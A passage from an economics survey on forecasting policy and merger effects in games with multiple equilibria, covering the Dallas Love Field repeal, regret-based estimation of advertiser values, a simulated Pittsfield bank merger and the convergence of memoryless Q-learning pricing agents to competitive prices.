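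These conditions are enough because airlines on a route with given costs and no restriction on entry face the same profits whether the law never applied or the government has just repealed it. The equilibria are therefore the same, and by the last condition each is as likely as before. The repeal only increases the number of such routes. If the game has a single equilibrium, the condition on selection holds automatically.

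With real data, unobserved influences on profit must also be unrelated to the characteristics that the policy changes, at least among markets that are alike in other observed respects. If the law covered routes that airlines disliked for reasons missing from the data, the unrestricted routes would be a poor guide to the restricted ones.

When a policy pushes some markets outside the range observed in the past, the forecast becomes an interval instead of a single number. Suppose this happens to 10% of markets, and the other 90% contribute 45 percentage points to a firm's predicted entry rate. The firm might enter none or all of the 10%, so its entry rate lies between 45% and 55%. Canen and Song show that these bounds are as narrow as the assumptions permit, because two games can both match all the past data while one produces the lower bound and the other the upper.

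Simulations also show what happens when the selection rule does change. Before the policy, a coin toss decides which of two firms gets each ambiguous market, and afterwards firm 1 gets them all. For small policies, firm 1's true entry rate can fall outside the bounds. For larger ones, it often falls inside again, only because the bounds are wider. When the selection rule changes mildly and few markets are ambiguous, the error stays below 3 percentage points.

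This method performs worst when new software affects only the selection rule. In the entry game with an intercept of 0.5, software that gave firm 1 all of the ambiguous markets instead of half would raise firm 1's entry rate by about 7 points. The decomposition would predict no change, because the observed characteristics of the markets would be the same.

### The Dallas forecast and what airlines did

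From 1979, the Wright Amendment restricted flights from Dallas Love Field to encourage airlines to use the newer, less central Dallas Fort Worth airport. Ciliberto and Tamer used an entry game to forecast how a repeal would affect 81 markets. They made no assumption about how an equilibrium is selected, and reported the largest increase in entry that their estimates allowed for each airline. After the repeal took effect in 2014, Canen and Song made decomposition forecasts from the pre-repeal data and compared them with the markets airlines served in 2015.

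They made each forecast twice, once with a linear regression and once with a more flexible method that averages over similar markets. The table gives the change in the share of the 81 markets that each airline served, in percentage points.

| | Linear forecast | Flexible forecast | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3.0 | 12.8 | 46.3 | −4 |
| Delta | −2.3 | 17.4 | 49.9 | 46 |
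| Southwest | 50.8 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 47.1 |
| United | −0.9 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 0 |

Both versions come within four points for Southwest and within five for United. Canen and Song write that both also capture American's negligible entry, but the flexible version misses it by almost 17 points, more than four times its standard error. The errors for Delta are 48 and 29 points. Each version is off by about 13 points on average across the four airlines.

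No airline exceeded the maximum that Ciliberto and Tamer predicted, but American's maximum was 46 points, so high that almost any outcome would have fallen below it. Canen and Song note that such a forecast leaves a range of roughly 0 to 50% of markets, which is too wide to help a policymaker much.

Delta's expansion could mean that the selection rule changed, but there are other explanations. Delta had bought Northwest Airlines in the meantime. It flew from Love Field only to Atlanta, and the data count each onward connection as a separate market, so a single business decision could appear as entry into dozens of markets. The agreement behind the repeal also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, and the forecasts don't account for this. The test is small, covering one repeal and four airlines, but it compares forecasts with a later outcome, unlike the tests of the locally robust refinement.

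### Reporting every outcome the model allows

Decomposition generally cannot forecast the effect of a merger, because the merger changes who the players are. Kline and Tamer can forecast it by computing the equilibria of the new game. They call their forecast the counterfactual predictive distribution set.

The economist starts with one admissible set of parameter values, draws many markets at random, and finds all the equilibria in each. Since the selection rule is unknown, any mixture of those equilibria is possible. For example, in the entry game with an intercept of 0.5 and an interaction effect of −1, both firms might have a cost shock of −1 in half of the markets and 0 in the other half. Both firms enter in the markets where the shock is −1, because their costs are lower. In the others, either firm may enter alone, or each may enter with probability one half, which leaves its rival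 indifferent between entering and staying out. The lower bound is the average of the lowest possible outcome in each market, and the upper bound is the average of the highest.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that firm 1 enters | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that at least one firm enters | 87.5% | 100% |
| Average number of firms | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average total profit per market | 0.50 | 0.75 |

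When firms randomise, an ambiguous market stays empty a quarter of the time, whereas at least one firm would otherwise enter every market. The average number of firms happens to be the same in every equilibrium here, but with other costs it would differ between equilibria.

The economist repeats the calculation for every parameter value in the identified set and reports the lowest and highest results. A Bayesian step then adds the uncertainty from the finite sample. Kline and Tamer prove that, apart from sampling error, the resulting set contains exactly the forecasts compatible with the model and the data. Their study of airline entry took less than an hour to compute on consumer hardware.

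They also allow players to behave differently before and after the policy. An economist might assume that the old data reflect an equilibrium, because firms had years to settle into it, but assume only a learning rule or some weaker form of rationality for the period just after the change. That seems sensible for newly installed software, although it widens the range of predictions if the weaker assumption permits more outcomes.

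### When players are only roughly in equilibrium

Kline and Tamer assume that players exactly follow whatever solution concept the economist chooses. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) allows small mistakes. A player's regret is the payoff from the best available alternative minus the payoff from what the player did. In an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε, no player's expected regret exceeds ε, and an exact equilibrium is the case where ε is zero.

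Suppose an analyst has bids from one type of auction, but doesn't know how much each bidder values the item, and wants to forecast revenue under another type. For each recorded bid, the analyst looks for a possible value and a bid the same person might make under the new rules, such that the bidder's regret is at most ε in both auctions. Many combinations usually qualify, so the analyst reports the lowest and highest revenue among them. If ε is zero and there is a single equilibrium at each stage, both figures equal the conventional forecast.

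Peysakhovich and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated bids from two-bidder first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. The bidders' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers used these bids to forecast revenue from second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, and from first-price auctions with more bidders. Even when ε was 0.001 or 0.01, the forecast ranges were much wider than the sampling error.

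A short calculation explains why. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction bids Δ below its value, and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability Δ, the bidder loses an auction it should have won, and the gain it misses is then Δ/2 on average. Its regret is therefore only Δ²/2. But if both bidders do the same, revenue falls by about Δ, so a tolerance of ε permits a fall of about

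$$\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.01, the seller's revenue can fall by 0.14 from its normal level of 0.33, a loss of over 40%, even though the mistake costs a bidder at most 3% of a winner's average gain. At ε = 0.001, revenue can still fall by 0.045. Uncertainty about the bidders' values in the original auction lowers the pessimistic forecast further.

The width of the range also depends on how informative the original data are. In a longer version of the paper, the data come from a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, below which the seller won't sell. Someone who values the item at less than 0.5 gains nothing from any bid below the reserve, so we can infer little about the bidder's value from such bids. Forecasts are therefore very uncertain for a lower reserve price and tighter for a higher one.

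In another experiment, three students compete for places at schools A, B and C, which each student values at 5, 4 and 0. The Boston mechanism first gives as many students as possible their first choice, so a student who prefers A may list B first to avoid ending up at C. That list looks the same as an honest list from a student who prefers B. If the system switched to letting students choose in random order, which removes any reason to misreport, truthful reporting might rise by 26% or not at all. Forecasts for the opposite switch are much narrower, because honest lists show the students' preferences.

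Reports can reveal little about what people want even when honest reporting is optimal. In a further experiment, groups of 11 people choose a point on a line, either by taking the median of their reports or by taking the average and charging each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. Honest reporting is best under both rules. Under the median rule, a person who exaggerates rarely changes the result and so loses almost nothing, while under the charging rule exaggerating also changes what the person pays. The same tolerance ε therefore leaves different amounts of uncertainty about what people wanted.

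Calculating the exact bounds is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Peysakhovich and colleagues prove this even for two recorded actions with one possible type each, where a type is a player's private preferences and information. They also prove it for new games with only two players and finitely many types, even when the analyst would accept any approximate equilibrium rather than the best or worst one.

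They use an approximate procedure instead. Each recorded action becomes a fictitious player, which repeatedly chooses a type and a new action. For the pessimistic forecast, it picks the lowest-revenue choice among those within ε of its best response to the others' past choices. If the procedure settles, it has found an approximate equilibrium that no single fictitious player can make worse for the seller while keeping its own regret strictly below ε. But it may never settle, and several players might lower revenue further by changing their choices together. A reported range can therefore be too narrow, a drawback in a method meant to show the worst case.

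### Choosing a single number by maximum entropy

A regulator deciding on a merger may need one forecast, however wide the honest range. Jun and Pinkse (2020) studied how to choose a defensible point prediction in an entry game with two firms. One approach is maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread probabilities that are consistent with what the analyst knows. If equilibrium k has probability p_k, the analyst maximises

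$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

With two equilibria and no other information, maximum entropy gives each a probability of one half. Unlike in the locally robust refinement, this even split is itself the forecast. In the entry game where firm 1's chance of entry lies between 43% and 57%, the forecast is 50%. If the analyst knew that firm 1 gets at least 70% of ambiguous markets, the maximum-entropy forecast would be that it gets exactly 70%, the permitted value closest to an even split.

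The forecast depends on which equilibria the analyst counts, even when the market itself is unchanged. In the ambiguous markets in the example above, the firms may also randomise. If the analyst counts only the two equilibria without randomisation, the predicted probability that no firm enters is zero. If the analyst adds the randomised equilibrium and gives each of the three equal probability, this probability rises to one in twelve.

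A neutral guess can also predict an outcome that never occurs. If sellers charge either 10 or 6, equal probabilities give an average price of 8. That might be a good forecast of the average across many markets, but no single market would have that price. If the sellers' software always led to the collusive price of 10, the forecast would be 2 too low in every market. Maximum entropy represents the analyst's ignorance of the selection rule and uses no information about how the players learn.

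### Inferring values from advertisers who are still learning

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace the assumption of equilibrium with an assumption about how bidders learn. They study the auctions search engines use to sell advertising space. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks the bids after weighting each by a score for the advertiser. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The bidders are unlikely to always be in equilibrium, because the auction runs anew for every search, competitors keep changing their bids, and many large advertisers use software to adjust their own.

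Nekipelov and colleagues assume instead that each advertiser has low regret over time. Let U(b, b₋ᵢ; v) be the payoff to advertiser i from bidding b when the others bid b₋ᵢ and a click is worth v. Over T periods, the advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every fixed bid b′,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(b_i^t, b_{-i}^t; v) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(b', b_{-i}^t; v) - \epsilon.$$

This means that a bidder could not have earned more than ε extra per period by making the same bid throughout, given how the others behaved. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee that this regret shrinks with time, even if their only feedback is their own payoffs. If nobody's behaviour changes, zero regret is equivalent to equilibrium.

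Regret can also be negative. Suppose two firms face an ambiguous market repeatedly and take turns entering it. A firm earns 0.5 when it enters alone and loses 0.5 when both enter, so each firm averages 0.25 per period by taking turns. It would have averaged zero if it had always entered or never entered, so its regret is −0.25.

In the advertising auction, the payoff is the value of the clicks minus their cost. Let ΔP(b′) be the change in the average probability of a click if the advertiser had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average payment. The condition then becomes

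$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \epsilon \quad\text{for every } b'.$$

Each bid an advertiser could have made instead limits what a click could be worth to it. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 2 more clicks per 100 auctions and cost $6 more. An advertiser with no regret can't value a click at more than $3, or the higher bid would have been better. If a lower bid would have lost 3 clicks and saved $6 over the same 100 auctions, a click must be worth at least $2. Allowing regret of one cent per auction widens the range from $2–$3 to about $1.67–$3.50.

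Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the 2 extra clicks had cost only $3, a click would have to be worth both at most $1.50 and at least $2. The two limits meet at $1.80 once ε reaches 0.6 cents. The data therefore yield a set of pairs, each with a possible value and the regret it implies. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that makes regret smallest relative to the payoff of the best fixed bid. This also assumes that the advertiser learned as well as is consistent with the data.

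They applied the method to one week of data from nine advertisers on Bing. The advertisers were all in the same industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour. Each had many listings, which are separate ads with their own bids. In a typical account, the bids on almost 30% of listings were consistent with practically no regret. The relative regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average, and those with more regret bid a slightly smaller fraction.

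Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret on a listing as a sign that the bidder was still learning. That is plausible, but a relative regret of 40% means earning only 60% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which fits poorly with the assumption of low regret. The method also assumes that a click's value stayed constant all week, so a change in demand could look like poor learning. The researchers could not check their estimates against true values, because nobody outside the companies knows what a click was worth to them.

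Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision surprisingly little. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of sampled auctions. An earlier method that assumes equilibrium achieves N^(−1/3), so the two rates differ by only a logarithmic factor.

### Comparing the methods on colluding software

| Method | Assumption about players | Assumption about the selection rule | Result |
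|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Equilibrium | Unchanged where the equilibria are unchanged | One value, or a range outside the observed data |
| Counterfactual predictive distribution set | Any chosen solution concept | None | Range |
| Robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction | Regret of at most ε before and after | None | Range that widens with ε |
| Maximum entropy | Equilibrium | As even as the known facts allow | One value |
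| Regret-based estimation | Low average regret over time | None | Range of private values, or one value if the analyst minimises regret |

Lomys and Magnolfi have since developed a version of regret-based estimation for data generated by AI agents in online marketplaces. But regret-based estimation is unsuitable for detecting collusion, because it defines regret with the other players' actions held fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two players who cooperate forever each earn 3 per round. Defecting against the same sequence of moves would have earned 5, so each has a regret of 2 in every round. The regret is the same whether the players are memoryless Q-learning agents that never try defection or patient players who cooperate because they fear punishment, even though the patient players are in equilibrium in the repeated game.

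An analyst who assumed low regret would misread such a market. Suppose two sellers of an identical product each have a unit cost of 4 and charge 10, the most that buyers will pay. Each sells to half of the buyers and earns 3 per buyer in the market. Either seller could sell to every buyer and earn almost 6 per buyer by charging slightly less than 10. To explain why neither does, the analyst would have to infer that their unit cost is close to 10 and conclude that they are competing and making almost no profit.

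## Cash machines after a bank merger: letting a learning process choose

The forecasting methods described so far either leave the selection rule open or assume something about it. Lee and Pakes tried to derive it instead. They took a market with several possible equilibria, simulated how the firms would adjust after a merger, and counted how often they settled at each equilibrium.

### Seven banks and 170,544 allocations

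The market is Pittsfield, Massachusetts, where eight banks competed for customers partly through the number of cash machines they ran outside their branches. Ishii (2005) had estimated how each bank's profit depends on how many machines every bank runs. Lee and Pakes used these estimates, supposed that two of the banks merged, and gave the merged bank the machines of both. This left seven banks, with 9, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1 machines.

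They also supposed that the cost of running a machine changed unexpectedly. In each period, a bank with n machines pays

$$(b_0 + b_1)\,n + 20{,}000\,n^2$$

dollars. The bank knows b₀, but b₁ is a shock that it draws afresh each period from a normal distribution whose mean it does not know. Because of the squared term, each extra machine costs $40,000 more to run than the one before. A bank chooses its number of machines before it sees the next shock, and it pays nothing to install or remove one.

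There are 170,544 ways to allocate up to 15 machines among seven banks. An allocation is an equilibrium if no bank, knowing the mean of the shocks, would expect to gain by changing its own number of machines. Lee and Pakes checked every allocation for mean shocks of $20,000, $15,000, $10,000 and zero. Only five were equilibria for at least one of these values.

| Machines at each of the seven banks | Total | Mean shocks at which this is an equilibrium |
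|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 5, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 11 | $15,000 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 11 | $15,000 and $10,000 |
| 5, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 12 | all four |

Each mean shock allows at most three equilibria, which never differ by more than one machine at any bank. So a forecaster who doesn't know the selection rule can still predict that, with a mean shock of $15,000, the town will end up with 11 or 12 machines and the first bank will cut its machines from nine to four or five. That is precise enough to be useful, unlike the forecast that American Airlines might enter anything up to 46% of the Dallas markets. However, the cash machine forecast treats Ishii's profit estimates as exact.

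There are so few equilibria largely because the banks differ, for example in the number and location of their branches. If all seven were identical and the first allocation in the table were an equilibrium, every reshuffling of it among the banks would be one too, giving at least 210 equilibria. Each of those 210 would have ten machines in total, so one could still predict the total but not how many machines a particular bank would have. Lee and Pakes expect their results would also change a good deal if the banks could choose their branches as well as their machines.

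### Two ways of learning

Lee and Pakes simulated two learning processes to see which equilibrium the banks would reach. Under best-response dynamics, each bank assumes that its rivals will repeat their last period's choices, and chooses the number of machines that would then be most profitable. Under fictitious play, each bank treats its rivals' next move as a random draw from all their moves since the merger, with every period equally likely.

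The entry game from earlier sections shows how much this can matter. Suppose firm 1 earns 0.6 if it enters alone and loses 0.4 if both firms enter. Firm 2 has slightly higher costs, so it earns 0.4 if it enters alone and loses 0.6 if both enter. Either firm entering alone is an equilibrium. Both firms start outside the market.

| Period | Best response | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither enters | neither enters |
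| 2 | both enter | both enter |
| 3 | neither enters | firm 1 enters |
| 4 | both enter | firm 1 enters |

In period 2, each firm expects the other to stay out, so both enter and lose money. Under best response, each then expects the other to enter again, so both leave, and they repeat this cycle forever. Under fictitious play, after period 2, each firm has seen its rival in the market half of the time. Based on that frequency, firm 1 expects to gain 0.1 by entering and firm 2 expects to lose 0.1, so only firm 1 enters. Each later period confirms their beliefs, and they remain at that equilibrium.

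The Pittsfield banks also have to learn their costs. Under both processes, each bank estimates the mean shock by averaging the shocks it has received since the merger. A run ends when the allocation has stayed the same for 50 periods. Lee and Pakes combined the four mean shocks with three levels of variance. They simulated each combination 1,000 times under best response and 100 times under fictitious play, always starting from the allocation just after the merger.

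### Where the banks came to rest

With a mean shock of $15,000, the three variance levels correspond to standard deviations of $15,000, $7,500 and $3,750. The table shows the share of runs that ended at each equilibrium.

| Learning process and standard deviation | 11 machines (4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 2) | 11 machines (4, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 12 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, $15,000 | 27% | 40% | 33% |
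| Best response, $7,500 | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| Best response, $3,750 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Fictitious play, $15,000 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Fictitious play, $7,500 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Fictitious play, $3,750 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nearly every run ends with 12 machines under either learning process when the shocks vary little. When they vary a lot, the chance of that outcome is 33% under best response and 90% under fictitious play, even though the banks, their profits and the list of equilibria are the same. An analyst who assumed an unchanged selection rule would miss this difference.

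The variance matters because the banks start adjusting before they know their costs. With a standard deviation of $15,000, a bank's estimate is typically off by about that much after one period and by about $3,000 after 25. A run of expensive early periods can lead a bank to remove a machine, and its rivals then respond. By the time the estimates are accurate, the banks may have reached an allocation that is an equilibrium at the true mean cost, and then no bank has a reason to leave it.

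Lee and Pakes write that larger shocks seemed to spread the runs over more equilibria. Their table supports this except when the mean shock was $20,000. In that case, as the standard deviation rose from $5,000 to $20,000, the share of best-response runs that ended at the most common equilibrium rose from 82% to 89%. Under fictitious play, only 41% to 47% of runs ended at that equilibrium. There seems to be no simple rule for how noise affects which equilibrium the runs reach.

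Fictitious play also tended to leave the town with more machines, partly because the banks started with 14 machines and fictitious play gives more weight to history. But Lee and Pakes found a weaker tendency in the same direction when they started from allocations with fewer machines. In about 2% of best-response runs in one specification, the banks never settled because two of them kept adding and removing a machine in turn, much like the firms in the entry example.

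None of this changes the expected total number of machines much. With the $15,000 mean and the largest variance, the expected total is 11.3 under best response and 11.9 under fictitious play. The same shift in probabilities would have changed the forecast greatly if the equilibria had been as far apart as a collusive price and a competitive one.

Lee and Pakes call it "disconcerting" that the predictions depend on the learning process, because so little evidence existed on how firms actually learn. They conclude that learning can improve on the range given by the list of equilibria only if economists find out which process applies in which markets. Their study could not provide that evidence because the merger was hypothetical, so no later record of Pittsfield's cash machines can show which process predicted more accurately.

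### How electricity firms learned to bid

In *Methodology for Analyzing Market Dynamics*, Pakes (2014) still found surprisingly little evidence on how firms form beliefs about their rivals or about the effects of their own strategies. The most direct study so far is *Just starting out* by Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), which followed a new British electricity market for six years.

The market is for frequency response, a service that lets the grid operator adjust a generator's output at short notice to keep the grid's frequency within safe limits. Generating companies had to provide it at a fixed price until November 2005, when they began submitting monthly bids. *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium* (Pakes, 2018) explains why this market was a good place to watch firms learn. For the first three and a half years, all the participants already knew the industry and costs were fairly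 stable, so changes in their bids mostly reflected learning about the new rules and each other.

Bids rose at first, by different amounts and at different times. Some companies experimented by bidding differently for identical generators in the same power station. Then two companies cut their bids and took business from Drax, the eventual market leader, and the others gradually lowered theirs too. In the last phase, bids stayed within a narrow range, even though market conditions changed most in those years.

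The researchers compared equilibrium predictions with those of learning models. In the learning models, each company expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past, giving older bids geometrically less weight, and re-estimates demand as data come in. The two processes in the Pittsfield study are the extremes of this family. Best response uses only the last month's bids, while fictitious play weights all past bids equally. While bids were falling, a model that gave recent months more weight predicted them best. It did clearly better than the equilibrium model, which predicted that bids would drop almost at once to the level they reached only at the end of that phase. In the last phase, the two kinds of model gave nearly the same predictions.

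The equilibrium model did well in that last phase partly because the researchers estimated costs by assuming that companies made no systematic errors once bids had settled. They had no usable model of the first phase, when companies experimented and differed greatly from one another. That is a more serious limitation for anyone choosing among equilibria, because in Pittsfield early moves like these could determine which equilibrium the banks reached.

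Slow learning cost the companies little. If each had known demand and its rivals' bids in advance, profits would have been only 3.5% higher on average. As with the auction bidders in the previous section, market prices could be far from equilibrium even though each company lost little. Some companies also tried to coordinate on higher prices. In late 2007, Drax raised its bids sharply, held them for two periods and lowered them again when no rival followed. According to Pakes, others tried later, but none succeeded.

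### Learning as a selection device in later work

Economists have used learning to select equilibria mostly in markets where firms can quickly change what they sell. The best product for one firm in such a market depends on what its rivals sell, so there are usually several equilibria. Pakes describes two examples in *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics*. Nosko (2011) studied how Intel changed its range of processors after launching a much faster chip in 2006. Wollmann (2018), in *Trucks without Bailouts*, asked what would have happened to the American commercial vehicle market if the government had not rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2009. In both cases, the firms' existing products and past investments ruled out many equilibria, and an adaptation of reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, selected among the rest.

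The truck forecast depends heavily on whether rivals can change their products. When the two companies close their truck divisions, welfare falls by 11% if rivals can change only their prices, but by less than 1% if they can also add models to fill the gaps. Adding models is easy because the same cab fits many kinds of truck. Given the Pittsfield results, it would be useful to calculate the second figure under more than one learning process.

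In *A Method for Implementing Counterfactual Experiments in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, Aguirregabiria (2009) avoids choosing a learning process by assuming only that the selection rule does not jump from one equilibrium to another when the parameters change slightly. The economist can then approximate the unknown rule near the estimated parameters. A merger is hard to treat as a slight change because it removes a player. In Pittsfield, even lowering the mean shock from $20,000 to $15,000 eliminated two of the three equilibria.

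In the Gorman Lectures, Pakes (2025), in *Structural Analysis of Market Counterfactuals*, builds learning into the definition of equilibrium. In an experience-based equilibrium, a concept introduced by Fershtman and Pakes (2012), each firm does what it believes is most profitable, and its beliefs are correct on average in the situations it meets repeatedly. The firm need not know everything about its rivals or have a plan for situations that never arise. It can reach such an equilibrium by revising its estimate W of the long-run value of each action m:

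$$W(m) \leftarrow W(m) + \frac{1}{h}\,\big[V(m) - W(m)\big].$$

Here h is the number of times the firm has been in its current situation, and V(m) is what the action would have been worth given what the rivals did. This resembles Q-learning, except that in the simplest version the firm knows how profits depend on everyone's actions, so it can revise its estimates for actions it did not take. With that knowledge, the two memoryless agents in the first section would eventually have switched to defecting without any exploration.

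A market can still have many experience-based equilibria. A firm avoids actions it believes are unprofitable, and if such an action would lead to situations that never otherwise occur, the firm never finds out whether it is wrong. Different mistaken beliefs can then support different outcomes. Pakes notes that the market's starting position rules out some of these outcomes, and that if an economist is willing to choose a learning model, the model "will select out" a counterfactual or a distribution of counterfactuals.

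Pakes also suggests using equilibrium to predict the long run and learning models to predict the transition. This division works well when there is only one equilibrium. When there are several, the transition determines which one the market reaches, so an error in the learning model carries over into the long-run forecast.

Pakes acknowledges that the algorithm in the 2014 Gorman Lectures may also be too slow to describe real firms after a major change. It took 300 million iterations to compute an equilibrium for two electricity producers with five generators between them. Each iteration represents a day, so producers who learned only in this way would need about 820,000 years to reach the same precision. Real firms presumably learn from more than their own past results. An oil company, for example, can judge a drilling site by the wells already drilled nearby.

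## Q-learning sellers without memory: the stable outcome may arrive too late

Pakes suggested using equilibrium to predict the long run and a learning model to predict the transition. Xu and Zhao, in the August 2026 version of their paper, take a similar approach to pairs of memoryless Q-learning sellers. They study markets with a single competitive equilibrium and prove that rare exploration eventually brings the sellers to it. They also estimate how long this takes, and at many settings it is longer than any real market would last.

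### Counting the moves needed to leave a state

Xu and Zhao's theorem uses stochastic stability, a concept from Foster and Young (1990). The state of the learning process is the list of both sellers' estimates. If the sellers keep exploring with a constant probability ε, each state takes up a fixed share of the rounds in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as ε does.

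Suppose there are only two states, A and B. The agents leave A after any single exploratory move, which happens with probability of about ε per round. They leave B only if both explore in the same round, which happens with probability of about ε². In the long run they spend a share ε/(1+ε) of all rounds in A. This share is 9% when ε is 0.1, 1% when it is 0.01 and 0.01% when it is 0.0001. It approaches zero as ε does, so only B is stochastically stable.

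Rarer exploration makes the long-run prediction sharper, but agents also take longer to reach the predicted outcome. Agents that start in A stay there for 1/ε rounds on average, which is 10 rounds when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when it is 0.0001.

With many states, the analyst compares the easiest routes between them. A route of single moves, however long, counts as easier than one that needs two moves at once, because for small enough ε the agents will complete any given chain of single moves before they happen to explore together.

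### Any matching price can persist

In Xu and Zhao's main simulations, two sellers with no costs choose among 100 prices spaced evenly from 0.1 to 1. Buyers will pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge the same price above 0.1, either can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to charge 0.1. The theorem also covers the prisoner's dilemma and auctions between two bidders who value the item equally.

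Suppose the sellers never explore, and δ is 0.9. If both charge 1, each earns 0.5 per round, for a discounted total of 5. If each seller estimates the value of charging 1 at exactly 5 and the value of every other price lower, neither the estimates nor the prices ever change. A seller that cut its price to 0.9 would earn 0.9 in the next round, but neither seller tries it. The sellers can get stuck in the same way at 0.6, with estimates of 3, or at any other price.

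The sellers cannot keep charging different prices, because the one with the higher price sells nothing and its estimate for that price falls until another price looks better. Xu and Zhao prove that, without exploration, the sellers always settle permanently on some matching price. The starting estimates and the early rounds determine which one.

The one-round game has only one equilibrium, a price of 0.1, so the other 99 of these 100 resting points are not equilibria. Canen and Song's sensitivity S would be zero, because a selection rule would have nothing to choose between. The forecast of 0.1 would therefore look fully robust, even though it could be wrong by a factor of ten.

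A repeated-game model of the market would add equilibria with high prices, but those depend on threats that memoryless sellers cannot carry out. In that model, two sellers would stop colluding when the discount factor δ falls below 1/2, whereas memoryless sellers can stay at a high price at any δ, including zero.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) show in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can reach such a resting point even after exploring for a while. Their firms begin with every estimate at zero and experiment for a limited time. With some positive probability, all the firms happen to charge the same high price throughout that time, so none learns that undercutting is profitable. The same can happen at the competitive price, so chance during the experimental phase can select either. Chica and colleagues adopt the term "spurious" for this kind of collusion, in which the software has failed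 to find the profitable undercut.

### One experiment begins the way out

Continued exploration makes all of these resting points temporary except the competitive one. For example, the two cooperating agents from the first section play the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and their Q-values are 30 for cooperation and 10 for defection.

When one agent experiments with defection, its estimate for defection rises. Both agents then continue to cooperate, but in a different absorbing state, where they remain until the next experiment. If only this agent experiments, and rarely enough for the other estimates to settle between experiments, its 23rd defection raises its estimate for defection above 30, and it begins to defect by choice.

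Now that the first agent is defecting, its partner earns nothing by cooperating. After about 110 rounds, the partner's estimate for cooperation has fallen below 10, and it defects too. The first agent's estimate for cooperation is still 30, so it occasionally goes back to cooperating as its estimate for defection falls. Each time, its estimate for cooperation drops because its partner is defecting. Eventually both agents defect in every round.

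Getting back to cooperation is harder. Once the agents have settled into defection, they estimate the value of defecting at 10 and of cooperating at 9, which is the value of earning nothing now and defecting afterwards. If one agent tries cooperating alone, it earns nothing and its estimate for cooperating stays at 9. If both try it in the same round, each earns 3 and the estimate rises to 9.3, still below 10. At this learning rate, both would have to cooperate in the same round four times to raise the estimate above 10, and neither could cooperate alone in between, because that would lower its estimate again.

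Xu and Zhao prove the same asymmetry for every game in their class. From any absorbing state with a price above the lowest, a chain of single experiments leads to a competitive state, which the sellers can leave only if at least two experiments happen at once. Only that competitive state is therefore stochastically stable. The result holds for any learning rate, discount factor and starting estimates, as long as the chances of exploring each action all shrink at the same pace, as under ε-greedy exploration.

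Each of these games has only one equilibrium, so the theorem does not help predict which of several equilibria agents will reach. Xu and Zhao leave open what happens in games with several, such as an online advertising auction with three unequal bidders. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that remember past play, like those in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Stochastic stability does not always imply competition, since *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses the same concept to explain persistent collusion.

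### Undercutting, rebounds and inflated estimates

In simulations with 100 prices, the sellers undercut each other step by step, but often both jump back to higher prices before they reach the lowest one. The undercutting starts when one seller tries a slightly lower price, wins every buyer and adopts that price. The other then loses all its sales and goes lower still.

Q-learning can greatly overrate low prices. Suppose both sellers charge 1 and rate that price at 5. If one of them tries a price of 0.2, it earns 0.2, and the update adds the discounted value of its best price, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Its estimate for 0.2 moves towards 4.7. But a seller that always charged 0.2 would earn a discounted total of only 2, even if it served every buyer. The estimate is higher because it includes the value of going back to charging 1.

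Later the high price collapses, and a price of 0.2, rated at 4.7, becomes this seller's highest-rated option. The seller now wins every buyer but earns only 0.2 per round, so the estimate falls. With α = 0.15, it reaches 4.58 after three rounds, and the seller switches to another price rated at 4.6. Its rival has been selling nothing and is also looking for a better price. If both land on higher prices, undercutting begins again.

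The sellers' estimates do not return to their earlier values, even though the resulting prices look like an endless cycle. The seller adopted the price of 0.2 when its estimated value was 4.7 and abandoned it at 4.58. Apart from ties, the estimate for a price is always lower when a seller abandons it than when the seller adopted it. If nothing restored these losses, the estimates for all the higher prices would eventually fall below the value of competing at the lowest price.

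Xu and Zhao build their proof on this. They rank absorbing states first by one seller's estimates for the lowest prices, then by the price the sellers charge, so a rebound to a higher price can still count as progress. Only the other seller experiments along the path they construct, so nothing inflates the first seller's estimates again.

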